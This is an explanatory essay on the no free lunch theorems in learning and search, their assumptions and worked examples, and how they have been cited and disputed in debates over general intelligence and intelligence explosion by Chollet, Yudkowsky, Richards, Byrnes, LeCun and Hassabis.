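# No Free Lunch Theorems in AI Debates: Sound Uses and Overreach

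## What the no free lunch theorems say and what they assume

No free lunch theorems are mathematical results about algorithms that learn from data or search for good solutions. The best-known ones show that if every possible problem counts equally, all learning algorithms have the same average performance, and so do all search algorithms. An algorithm that beats random guessing on some problems must do worse than random guessing on others. David Wolpert, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, published the theorem on learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, the theorem on search in 1997. He credits the name to the computer scientist David Haussler, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald note in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (2021).

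Writers on artificial intelligence have since cited "no free lunch" as proof that general intelligence cannot exist, that learning machines need built-in assumptions, that nobody can guarantee the safety of an AI system, and that robustness requires a trade-off. Some mean one of Wolpert's theorems, others mean a different textbook theorem with the same name, and some mean only the slogan, that there is a trade-off. These meanings are easy to confuse because the theorems are short and their assumptions look harmless.

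### Learning from examples

In supervised learning, an algorithm receives training data, which is a list of inputs with their correct labels, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog". It uses the list to produce a rule that labels every input, including those not on the list. The true rule that links inputs to labels is called the target function, and the algorithm's only information about it comes from the training data.

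The labels in the list don't logically determine the labels outside it. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example in which the inputs and labels are both the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and the target function is known to send 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The rule "the label equals the input" fits the data and sends 0 to 0. The rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with arithmetic that wraps round at 19, also fits the data but sends 0 to 9. For each of the 19 possible labels of 0, the same number of rules fit the data and give that label, about 15 quintillion.

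Nearly everyone picks the first rule, though the data do not require it. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one prediction over another when the data allow both. The underlying worry goes back to David Hume, who argued in 1739–40 that past experience gives no logical ground for conclusions about cases beyond it. The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* traces this idea from Hume through a 1980 paper by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell to the theorems of the 1990s.

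### Wolpert's theorem on supervised learning

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared learning algorithms without favouring any target function over any other. He did so with a uniform prior, the assumption that every possible target function is equally probable. He also counted only off-training-set error, which is the error rate on inputs that did not appear in the training data. Take a finite set of inputs, a finite set of labels and a plain count of wrong answers. Then for any two algorithms A and B, and any training data d,

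E(error | d, A) = E(error | d, B).

The left side is A's average off-training-set error over all the target functions that fit the data, and the right side is B's. With two labels, both averages equal one half. Equivalently, if each target function is weighted by the size of the gap between A's and B's errors on it, the functions that favour A have the same total weight as those that favour B.

Two years earlier, Schaffer (1994) had published a version of the result in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, which cites Wolpert's preliminary work. The paper treats performance as something that can be positive or negative, and proves that gains in some learning situations come with equal losses in others. Critics accepted the mathematics at once but disputed its relevance. *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* argues that the sum of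 these gains and losses matters only in a uniformly random universe.

A case small enough to check by hand illustrates the whole proof. The inputs are the eight strings of three bits, from 000 to 111, and each has a label of 0 or 1, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible target functions. In the training data, 000, 001 and 010 have the label 0, and 100 and 101 have the label 1, so every label equals the first bit of its input. The other three inputs, 011, 110 and 111, are unseen. Each can have either label, so exactly eight of the 256 functions fit the data. The table lists these eight functions and the number of errors that three predictors make on each.

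| True labels of 011, 110, 111 | Errors of "first bit" (predicts 0, 1, 1) | Errors of "always 0" (predicts 0, 0, 0) | Errors of "opposite of first bit" (predicts 1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

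Any other predictor does equally well on average. Whatever three labels it outputs, one completion agrees with all of them, three disagree with one label, three disagree with two, and one disagrees with all three. A more sophisticated way of using the five known labels doesn't change this, because the resulting guess is still one of the eight rows. "Always 0" even contradicts two of the training labels, yet on average it does no worse on the unseen inputs.

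More generally, Ebtekar and colleagues point out that with n inputs, k labels and m observations, k^(n−m) functions fit the data, and at any unseen input each label occurs in exactly k^(n−m−1) of them. Every guess is therefore right for one in k of these functions. Someone who starts from the uniform prior and updates it by the rules of probability reaches the same result. In the example, the five labels eliminate 248 functions, but the belief about each of the other three inputs is still an even split. A uniform prior over functions is equivalent to a separate fair coin flip for each input's label, so the observed labels carry no information about the others.

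Sterkenburg and Grünwald also consider the case where the same input can have different labels on different occasions. With uniform weights over all possible label probabilities, the expected error on unseen inputs is again one half. Getting feedback after each guess does not help either. Their example is a person who predicts on three successive mornings whether breakfast will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods, and each method is right every time in exactly one history and wrong every time in exactly one other.

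The choice of error measure matters more. Most work in learning theory measures error over all inputs, including those in the training data, and by that measure algorithms differ even under a uniform prior. In the eight-input case, an algorithm that memorises its five labels makes 1.5 errors out of 8 on average, or about 19 percent. An algorithm that reverses those labels makes 6.5 errors, or about 81 percent. Their average error rates are equal only when the training inputs are excluded. Wolpert regards this off-training-set error as the more natural measure of generalisation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald are less sure, because when labels are noisy there is still something to learn about inputs that have already appeared.

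The theorems also depend on how errors are penalized. Suppose a learner may answer with any number between 0 and 1, and its loss is the squared distance from the true label, which is either 0 or 1. A learner that always answers 1/2 has a loss of 1/4 every time. A learner that always commits to 0 or 1 has a loss of 0 when right and 1 when wrong, which averages 1/2 under the uniform prior. The first learner does better on average, even though no target function is assumed to be more likely than another. Wolpert knew that such exceptions exist and published a companion paper titled *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996).

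### What happens when the weights change

We now change only the prior, keeping the eight inputs and the five labels. Before any data arrive, someone flips a fair coin. On heads, the target function is "label equals first bit". On tails, it is drawn uniformly at random from all 256 functions.

Five labels then come in, and all five match the first bit. On heads, that was certain. On tails, it had a chance of 1 in 32. The probability of heads, given the data, is therefore

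(1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/32) = 32/33.

On the unseen inputs, a learner that predicts the first bit is always right after heads and right half the time after tails. Its expected accuracy is 32/33 + 1/2 × 1/33 = 65/66, about 98.5 percent. Its expected number of errors on the three unseen inputs has dropped from 1.5 to about 0.05. The algorithms also no longer perform equally, since a learner that predicts the opposite of the first bit has an expected accuracy of 1.5 percent.

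Learning also works when the favoured rule starts with a probability much lower than one half. If it starts at only 1/33, five matching labels raise its probability to one half, and accuracy on unseen inputs rises to 75 percent. In a space of eight inputs, a modest departure from the uniform prior is enough to make learning work.

But unequal weights help a learner only if they match its predictions. Suppose the coin had instead favoured the rule "the first bit for the five inputs in the training data, the opposite for the other three". The learner would receive the same five labels, and the favoured rule's probability would again rise to 32/33, but a learner that predicts the first bit would now be right 1.5 percent of the time. The learner can't tell from the data which of the two rules the coin favours.

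Wolpert has a general formula behind this. For search, where it takes its simplest form, Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes the probability that an algorithm reaches a given level of performance as a sum over all functions f, in which each term multiplies two numbers:

P(performance) = Σ P(f) × D(f, algorithm).

P(f), which depends only on the world, is the probability that the world presents f. D, which describes only the algorithm, is the probability that the algorithm reaches that level on f. An algorithm performs well when D is high for the functions that P makes likely, and a similar formula applies to learning. Under a uniform prior, P is the same for every f, so no algorithm matches it better than any other. Whether anyone should believe that P is uniform is disputed. Wolpert himself calls the uniform prior a tool for proofs and does not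 recommend it as a description of the world.

### The worst-case theorem of the textbooks

Many students meet a different theorem under the same name. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove it as Theorem 5.1. Choose any learning algorithm for problems with two labels, and any number m of training examples smaller than half the number of inputs. Then there is a probability distribution over labelled inputs with two properties:

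- Some function labels every input from the distribution correctly, so that its error is zero.
- With a probability of at least 1/7 over the draw of the m training examples, the algorithm outputs a rule whose error is at least 1/8.

So the problem is solvable, but this algorithm has a fair chance of failing at it. The learner that succeeds may be trivial, such as one that ignores its data and always outputs the correct function for this particular problem.

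The proof resembles the count over completions. It takes 2m inputs, labels each by a fair coin flip, and draws m training examples from them uniformly at random, with repeats allowed. The training set covers at most half of the inputs, so the next input drawn is new with probability at least 1/2, and on a new input the algorithm's guess is wrong with probability 1/2. Averaged over all labellings, the expected error is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so at least one labelling, the hard problem, must give an expected error of 1/4 or more. The constants 1/8 and 1/7 follow because error never exceeds 1. If it reached 1/8 with probability below 1/7, its mean would be less than 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 1/8 = 1/4.

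The lower bound on error rises as the ratio of inputs to training examples grows. If inputs outnumber training examples by 100 to 1, some labelling forces an expected error of at least 49.5 percent, nearly the 50 percent expected from coin flips. The theorem is mathematically beyond doubt, and *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) gives a proof that a computer can check.

Sutherland's lecture notes *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch* (2024) emphasize that the hard problem is chosen after the algorithm and the number of examples are fixed, and is tailored to both. A different algorithm has a different hard problem, and the same algorithm may succeed on the original problem with more data. There need not be any single problem on which an algorithm fails however much data it gets.

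Wolpert's theorem is an average-case result. It gives mean performance under a stated distribution of problems, so anyone who rejects that distribution can set the conclusion aside. The textbook theorem is a worst-case result. Its proof uses coin flips, but its conclusion doesn't involve them and holds whatever one believes about the world. In exchange, the conclusion is weaker, establishing only that some bad problem exists for each learner. The theorem alone doesn't show how common such problems are, whether anyone will ever meet one, or whether two algorithms are equally good.

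Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the theorem to show why a learner needs prior knowledge, and then show how much a little of it helps. Suppose the inputs are numbers and the learner may assume that the label is 1 below a single cut-off and 0 above it. There are infinitely many possible cut-offs, yet 74 examples are enough to get the error below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, however the inputs are distributed and wherever the cut-off lies.

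In general, whether a class of rules can be learned depends on its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which is the size of the largest group of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For cut-offs the dimension is 1, since no cut-off labels a smaller number 0 and a larger one 1. If the dimension is finite, a suitable algorithm can learn any rule in the class from a number of examples fixed in advance, but if it is infinite, the coin-flip argument applies at every sample size, so no fixed number of examples is enough.

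### The theorem on search

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) deals with a different task, search. A search algorithm works on a function that assigns a value to every point in some space, such as a length to every possible delivery route, and tries to find a point with a low value. It evaluates one point at a time and uses the values found so far to choose the next point. It receives no training data in advance, and it only has to find one good point rather than predict the function everywhere.

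The no free lunch theorem for optimization compares two algorithms over all possible cost functions. For any sequence of m costs, both algorithms produce that sequence in m evaluations on the same number of functions. Any score computed from the sequence, such as the lowest cost so far, therefore has the same average for both. On average over all cost functions, an algorithm that always moves downhill is no better at finding low points than one that always moves uphill.

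The proof again relies on independent draws. If all functions are equally probable, the cost of each point is drawn independently from the same distribution, so the next cost has that distribution whichever unvisited point the algorithm picks. Toussaint shows this in a few lines in his lecture slides *No Free Lunch* (2024). He considers the theorem almost trivial and thinks the hard part is deciding what to make of it. He advises engineers to find out what their methods assume, because "you must assume something".

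Several conditions limit the theorem:

- The space of points and the set of costs are both finite. On a digital computer they always are. For continuous spaces Toussaint reports a dispute over whether a suitable distribution even exists.
- Only evaluations of new points count. An algorithm that keeps returning to old points does worse in practice, but Wolpert and Macready leave repeats out of the tally.
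- Running time does not count, nor does anything else apart from the sequence of costs.
- The function is a black box. Methods that use the costs of partial solutions, such as the technique known as branch and bound, fall outside the theorem.

Algorithms with equal averages can also differ in the size of their wins and losses. One may beat another by a wide margin on a few functions but lose narrowly on many others. Wolpert confirms that such pairs exist and speculates that they might one day justify some of the rules of thumb practitioners rely on, but little more is known about them. The search theorem can also be stated without a prior, by replacing the uniform weights with an adversary. A note in The Bactra Review's *Truth from Trash* recommends this version and refers readers to a 1998 paper by Joseph Culberson.

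### Which sets of problems qualify

No one has to solve every possible problem, but the search theorem also holds on some smaller sets of functions. It holds exactly when the set is closed under permutation, meaning that whenever the set contains a function, it also contains every function made by shuffling that function's values among the points.

Suppose the task is to find a point with the value 1 among three points whose values are 0 or 1. The three functions with a single 1 are 100, 010 and 001. Shuffling the values of any of them gives a function in the same set, so the set is closed under shuffling. An algorithm that visits the points from left to right finds the 1 after one, two or three evaluations, depending on the function, for an average of 2. Any other order gives the same average. Without 001, the set is no longer closed, because shuffling 100 can produce 001. Going from left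 to right then takes 1.5 evaluations on average, while starting with the third point takes 2.5.

Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that all search algorithms have the same average performance on a set of equally probable functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, starts from this condition to ask when the averages that benchmarks report no longer match the theorem.

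Igel and Toussaint (2001), in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, proved that closed sets make up a negligible share of all sets. With three points and two values there are eight functions, which form 255 non-empty sets. Shuffling never changes how many 1s a function has, so the functions fall into four families, with zero, one, two or three 1s. A closed set contains either all of a family or none of it, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 closed sets out of 255, about 6 percent. With eight points, as in the three-bit string example, there are 511 closed sets out of roughly 10⁷⁷.

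People give these numbers too much weight. Real problems do not come from drawing a set of functions at random, and treating all sets as equally likely brings back a uniform prior one level up. Igel and Toussaint give a better argument, based on structure. In most real problems, some points are neighbours and others are not. Two delivery routes, for example, may differ by a single swap or have nothing in common. Suppose no function in some field has its best point right next to its worst. Some shuffle of the function values would put the two side by side, so the functions in that field do not form a closed set. A limit on the number of local minima also breaks closure, as does almost any constraint that refers to neighbours.

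The probabilities need not be uniform either. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) shows that all search algorithms perform equally if and only if any two functions that are shuffles of each other have the same probability. Functions that are not shuffles of each other may have different probabilities. For example, the theorem still holds if 000 has probability 0.7 and 100, 010 and 001 each have probability 0.1. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (Marshall and Hinton, 2009) calls such a distribution "block uniform".

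The "only if" half can be proved by comparing two algorithms. Suppose f and g are shuffles of each other with unequal probabilities. One algorithm visits all the points in a fixed order, and the other visits them in the shuffled order, so the second obtains from g the same sequence of values that the first obtains from f. Each algorithm gets a score of 1 if it obtains that exact sequence and 0 otherwise. The first algorithm's average score is then the probability of f, and the second's is the probability of g, so their averages differ.

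Some non-uniform weightings of problems still leave all algorithms equal on average. Under other weightings, some algorithms do better, but choosing one requires knowing which algorithms the weighting favours. Wolpert and Macready add that the algorithms also come out equal if one averages over all possible distributions of problems instead of over all problems. Structure that nobody has identified gives no reason to prefer one method. Igel and Toussaint claim only that violating the condition for equality opens the way to a "free appetizer".

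The condition for search is also weaker than the one for learning. Suppose each label is drawn independently and is 0 with 90 percent probability. Rearranging a function's labels among the inputs doesn't change its probability, so all search algorithms perform equally well on average. Yet a learner that always predicts 0 is right on about 90 percent of unseen inputs. An argument therefore can't use the search theorem's condition to establish the learning theorem's conclusion.

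Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result…*, restated the condition for search in terms of what an algorithm can infer from the points it has already evaluated. Algorithms perform equally well on average exactly when, after any series of evaluations and for any given cost, all unvisited points are equally likely to have that cost. The condition fails if a good score at one point makes a good score nearby more likely. Streeter then used two ideas about program length to find broad classes of functions for which it fails.

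The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while most strings of that length have no program much shorter than themselves. Changing the language changes any object's complexity by at most a fixed amount that depends only on the two languages. Solomonoff induction predicts with a weighted mixture of all programs, giving shorter ones more weight, and updates the weights as data come in. No computer can carry it out exactly, because that would require deciding which programs ever finish. Ebtekar and colleagues treat it as an ideal of learning with unlimited computation.

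Streeter's first class contains all functions whose complexity is below a bound of k bits. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of k bits or less, so if a function in the class has more than 2^(k+1) different shuffles, some of them must fall outside the class, which is therefore not closed under shuffling. Such a bound is realistic. If each candidate solution takes up 500 bytes and each score 4 bytes, a full table of scores would fill 2⁴⁰⁰⁵ bits, far beyond any conceivable memory, whereas the functions that engineers optimise are programs of perhaps tens of megabytes. His second class keeps all the functions but gives more weight to those with shorter programs, either directly or through the mixture that Solomonoff induction uses. Equality between algorithms fails there too. Whether such weights are justified is disputed, and Wolpert replies that they are simply one more prior.

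### Four questions for any argument that cites the theorems

Anyone who uses a no free lunch theorem in a debate should specify which theorem it is and what set of problems it covers. The worst-case theorem shows only that a bad problem exists for each learner. The learner may never encounter that problem, so the argument also needs a reason to think it will. If the theorem covers "all possible functions", most of those functions have no pattern at all. The tasks people care about form a far smaller set, and someone has to check whether the theorem's condition holds for that set too.

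An average over problems depends on how the problems are weighted, and an author who doesn't mention weights has usually made them uniform without noticing. The result also depends on what is measured. Different theorems cover errors on inputs absent from the training data, errors over a whole distribution of inputs, or costs per new evaluation. The theorem in question may not apply if someone cares about running time, graded penalties for near misses, or how two methods compare in the cases where they differ most.

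## Chollet's 2017 argument that general intelligence cannot exist

In 2017 François Chollet, the software engineer who created the deep learning library Keras, published an essay titled "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an AI slightly better than people at designing AI builds a better one, which builds a better one again, until machines are far more intelligent than humans. Chollet thought this idea misunderstands what intelligence is, and he offered the no free lunch theorem as proof. In the key paragraph, reprinted in Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* (2018), he writes that there is no "general" intelligence and that "we know this for a fact" from the theorem.

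His argument has roughly these steps:

1. No problem-solving algorithm beats random chance across all possible problems.
2. Intelligence is a problem-solving algorithm.
3. So intelligence only makes sense with respect to a specific problem. An octopus is specialised in being an octopus, and a human in being human.
4. If a mind depends on a specific problem, body, environment and upbringing, nobody can raise its intelligence indefinitely by improving the brain alone.
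5. So no AI will set off an explosion by redesigning itself.

Only the inference from step 1 to step 3 uses the theorem. Step 1 is a fair summary of Wolpert's result if one adds "on average, with every problem weighted equally". Step 3 doesn't follow from it, because an algorithm can do well across a very large set of problems without doing well on all possible problems. Chollet also pointed to the AI systems of the time, which played Go or sorted images and did nothing else. That was accurate in 2017, but a single model now writes software, proves theorems and holds conversations.

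Even if step 3 were true, step 5 would not follow from it. Designing AI systems is a specific problem, and a machine specialised in it might be enough to start the loop. The conclusion therefore depends on step 4, which the theorem does not support.

### The reply that only our world matters

Two replies appeared within days of each other in December 2017. In his blog post *Quickies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the theorem as the trivial statement that nothing outperforms brute-force search on random instances of a problem. He wrote that citing it to show anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign".

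Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His central point is that an AI has to perform well only in this world, which is orderly. Human brains evolved on Earth but still work on the Moon because the two places share basic regularities, such as the charge of an electron. People and AIs would both be helpless in a universe where each measurement was unrelated to the previous ones, but an AI doesn't need to work in that universe.

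Yudkowsky had made a shorter version of the case in Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*. He adds that a theorem prohibiting machine intelligence in general would also prohibit human brains, since they are physical systems that solve problems. He doesn't dismiss every result of this type, though. He counts the second law of thermodynamics as a no free lunch theorem in a loose sense, and it does forbid perpetual motion in our universe.

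### A coin example with numbers

To show how one method can be more general than another, Yudkowsky uses Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next flip a probability of heads equal to

(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2).

Under this rule, the probability that the next flip lands heads is one half before any flips and 5/6 after four heads and no tails. The rule follows from assuming that every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, which favours neither heads nor tails.

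MIRI's reply describes the rule's performance in words, and it is easy to put numbers on it. Suppose a predictor that gave probability p to what actually happened pays log₂(1/p) bits. Someone who always says 50-50 pays 1 bit per flip, or 200 bits over 200 flips. For Laplace's rule, multiply the successive probabilities. The sequence heads, heads, tails gets 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. In general, a particular sequence with k heads in n flips gets

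1 ÷ ((n + 1) × C(n, k)),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to place k heads among n flips. If heads come up 100 times out of 200, the rule pays about 203.5 bits, which is 3.5 bits worse than 50-50. If heads come up 146 times, it pays about 172 bits, a gain of 28.

The table compares three predictors with the 50-50 guess. The first always gives heads a probability of 73 percent, and the second is Laplace's rule. The third initially gives equal weight to Laplace's rule and to the hypothesis that the flips strictly alternate, starting with heads.

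| Bits gained or lost over 200 flips | 100 heads, no pattern | 146 heads, no pattern | 14 heads, no pattern | Strict alternation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 73 percent | −34 | +32 | −158 | −34 |
| Laplace's rule | −3.5 | +28 | +122 | −3.5 |
| Laplace's rule or alternation | −4.5 | +27 | +121 | +199 |

Someone who knows in advance that the coin lands heads 73 percent of the time beats Laplace's rule by less than 4 bits on the 146-head sequence, but does terribly if the coin turns out to be different. Watching for alternation loses 1 bit when there is none and gains 199 bits when there is. Yudkowsky ranks a method as more general if it does well, or nearly as well as the specialist, in more of the orderly worlds. He ranks people above Laplace's rule because they also notice patterns such as heads, tails, tails, repeated. He puts Solomonoff induction at the top, though whether it answers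 the theorems is a separate dispute.

All of this is consistent with the theorem. There are 2²⁰⁰ possible sequences, and if all of them count equally, then after any series of flips exactly half of the remaining sequences continue with heads. Any method of calling heads or tails therefore gets 100 calls right on average. A predictor's probabilities for these sequences must also add up to 1, so it can raise the probability of one sequence only by lowering that of others.

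The 50-50 guess scores about 2.8 bits better than Laplace's rule on average, just as the constant answer of 1/2 scores better on average when the loss is squared distance. Laplace's rule gains on sequences with at most 84 or at least 116 heads, about 3 percent of the total, and loses up to 3.5 bits on each of the others. Yudkowsky writes, "It may not be a free lunch, but it's not all that expensive".

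The theorem fixes the share of sequences on which a method succeeds. Any method of predicting coin flips gets at least 146 out of 200 right on only about 3 in 100 billion sequences. But that is still more than 10⁴⁹ sequences, and an orderly world might produce only sequences from that group.

Wolpert (2021) raises a relevant objection in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*. He argues that merely saying the real world isn't uniform establishes nothing about which learning algorithm to use, and that one has to defend a particular non-uniform prior. He also attacks the prior behind Laplace's rule, which is uniform over frequencies of heads instead of over sequences of coin flips, and says that thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict it.

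This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that the orderliness of the world is enough to determine which method to use. Yudkowsky's ranking also relies on a view, drawn from experience, of which kinds of order are common. But the objection doesn't save Chollet's argument. He claimed that general intelligence is impossible, and an algorithm that suits a wide range of problems in this world would refute that, whether or not anyone can prove in advance which algorithm it is.

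### The arguments that do not use the theorem

Much of the essay is about bodies, culture and the history of science. Chollet suspects that a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus would not survive long, because it has built-in expectations about hands, a mouth and moving eyes. Children who grow up without human culture, he writes, don't develop human intelligence. He adds that people with an IQ of 170 achieve no more than those with an IQ of 130, and that no human brain has ever designed an intelligence greater than its own. He also thinks that science has progressed at a roughly constant rate even though it keeps improving its own tools.

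Yudkowsky returns to the coin to answer the octopus example. A brain's built-in expectations could resemble the predictor that always estimates 73 percent, or they could resemble Laplace's rule applied as if 72 heads and 26 tails had already come up. The second predictor also begins at 73 percent, but after 1,000 further flips with only 70 heads, its estimate has dropped to 13 percent and is still falling. So we can't tell how far a mind can adapt from the fact that it starts out specialised. He also argues that every learner needs some experience, but not necessarily so much that progress must be slow.

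He suggests testing the claims about human limits by asking whether the same reasoning would have shown that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also depend on their environment, and even the cleverest of them don't build rockets. His other counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which surpassed everything people had learned about the game after three days of playing against itself. No individual human could have done that, so the range of human ability is a poor guide to what machines can do. Aaronson answered the claim about IQ by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein.

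These replies refute the general principle that human limits are also machine limits. They don't show that an explosion will happen, and MIRI states at the outset that it is judging only whether Chollet's arguments are valid. Yudkowsky broadly accepts Chollet's claim that scientific progress has been linear in recent history, but blames human bureaucracies, which he would not expect to hold back a single unified agent. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who agreed with parts of the essay, thought that science had been accelerating because each generation of tools helps to build the next. He expected this to continue through better tools and understanding, without anyone having to simulate a population of geniuses. These are disagreements about evidence. Aaronson also found some valuable criticisms in the essay, but nothing close to what computer scientists require before they call something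 impossible.

### Chollet's position in 2019

Two years later Chollet no longer denied that general intelligence exists. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over a scope of tasks, taking into account the knowledge it starts with (its priors), its experience, and how difficult the tasks are to generalise to. On this definition, a program that plays superb chess after unlimited training may have little intelligence, because its skill came from the volume of practice. Generality is a matter of degree and is always relative to some range of tasks.

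He also states the theorem more carefully than before. He writes that it assumes a uniform distribution over problems, and that the tasks that matter in our universe don't fit that assumption because the laws of physics make the universe a specialised environment. He then defines two ranges of tasks that are both narrower than the theorem's "any task at all". "Generality" covers the tasks within human experience, and "universality" would cover any task that something could practically tackle in our universe.

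Chollet doesn't think universality is a reasonable goal for AI, and he cites how specialised people are as evidence. People can quickly find close to the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. They are good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three and effectively unable to do it in four. He compares this with the human body, which evolved for running on the savanna and can also climb Mount Everest, but can't live on most of the planets we know of.

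The comparison is persuasive about people, but it doesn't depend on the theorem, which would hold even if people were excellent at finding long routes. The theorem also can't rule out universality in Chollet's sense, because that concerns only tasks in our universe.

Chollet still holds that learning from data requires assumptions about the data. He treats the assumptions people are born with as the source of their ability to learn. Infants expect objects to persist and hold together, and they expect some things around them to be agents with goals. He proposes testing machines on tasks that require only such shared assumptions, so that developers cannot get a high score by adding built-in knowledge or training. He also allows that future systems may have a wider scope than people or generalise better within the same scope, since there is no prior reason to think human efficiency is the maximum.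 Such systems, he writes, "would feature intelligence beyond that of humans". He no longer uses the theorem to argue that general intelligence cannot exist, as he did in the 2017 essay.

### Richards's restatement and Byrnes's reply

Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, revived the argument in a 2022 interview on the podcast The Inside View. He said that no learning algorithm outperforms all others on all tasks, so each either has strengths and weaknesses or is mediocre at everything. If artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system that is literally good at anything, then it is mathematically impossible.

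Richards's premise, that no learner comes first on every task, is weaker than Wolpert's theorem. It holds simply because for any single task there is a trivial algorithm that already contains the right answers. We also learn little from the choice between patchy and mediocre performance. A patchy algorithm can be excellent at everything people care about if it does badly only on tasks that no one will ever face, like the patternless sequences on which Laplace's rule loses its 3.5 bits.

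Richards went on to say much of this himself. The theorem covers all possible tasks, including bizarre ones that nobody needs an AI to do, and for the tasks people care about, "we don't have a mathematical proof". He still suspected that no single system would fold proteins, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and chat about a grandmother's latest visit. His reasons were practical. Language models transferred well to related tasks but not to arbitrary ones, and he read the results for Gato, a DeepMind model trained on many kinds of task, as showing that training within one domain still worked better. He accepted that human-level generality is possible and did not rule out something more general.

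People who cite the theorem in this way often mean that, with fixed computing power, memory and training time, a program built for one task can probably beat one built for many. The forum post *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant* distinguishes this claim about resources from the theorem. The claim is plausible, but it leaves open how large the advantage is. In arithmetic, for example, a specialist cannot be more accurate than a generalist that always gets the right answer.

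Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, replied in *Response to Blake Richards* (2022). He begins by explaining that he uses "general" as in "in general, Boston has nice weather", not as in a general proof, which a single exception would refute. Much of the later dispute between Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis is about the same word.

Byrnes's more substantial point is that a system need not contain every skill if it can produce what it lacks. He rewrites Richards's list so that the AI's job is to build systems for folding proteins, managing traffic, and so on. Then he imagines giving the young John von Neumann the relevant literature, a computing cluster and 30 years to work on one of these projects. Byrnes thinks von Neumann might succeed at any of them, although folding proteins and directing traffic have almost nothing in common. The projects share the skills of working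 out what kind of system would solve the problem and then building it. An AI with those skills could also copy itself, run much faster than a brain, and train other AIs for whatever it was bad at.

Richards had anticipated the last possibility. He said a society of specialists is good at many things, but he wondered whether one would call it an AGI. Byrnes would, without hesitation. They disagree there about what the term means, but they also disagree about a matter of fact, which is whether ability in one field carries over to others. Richards suspected that an AI good at writing AI code might be good at little else, even if some of the AIs it produced were good at other things. Byrnes expects the ability to understand problems and design solutions to carry over. His von Neumann example makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, and the answer depends on how actual systems behave outside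 the field they were trained in.

In a follow-up, *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, Byrnes imagines a single AI that does the work of the world's entire research community, as if every member thought a thousand times faster and could clone themselves at will. Such an AI would be compatible with the theorem, because it would still do no better than chance at predicting the rolls of a fair die. An AI that took a century to improve by one percent would also be compatible. The theorem rules out an algorithm that beats chance on average over all possible worlds, but it doesn't determine how quickly a system could improve in the actual world.

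## LeCun, Hassabis and the claim that AI must specialise

Two well-known AI researchers resumed the dispute over general intelligence in December 2025. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, was about to leave Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist. On 15 December, he said in *EP20* of the podcast The Information Bottleneck that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only feels general to us. In chess, one of his examples, people lack the memory and speed to explore many lines of play, so machines beat them easily.

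Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both men at length. Hassabis conceded the no-free-lunch point that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree around the problems it is learning. But by generality he meant that a system's architecture can, "in theory, in the Turing Machine sense", learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, with unlimited memory and the ability to run any program. Hassabis considers brains and large AI models to be approximate Turing machines. On chess, he found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game.

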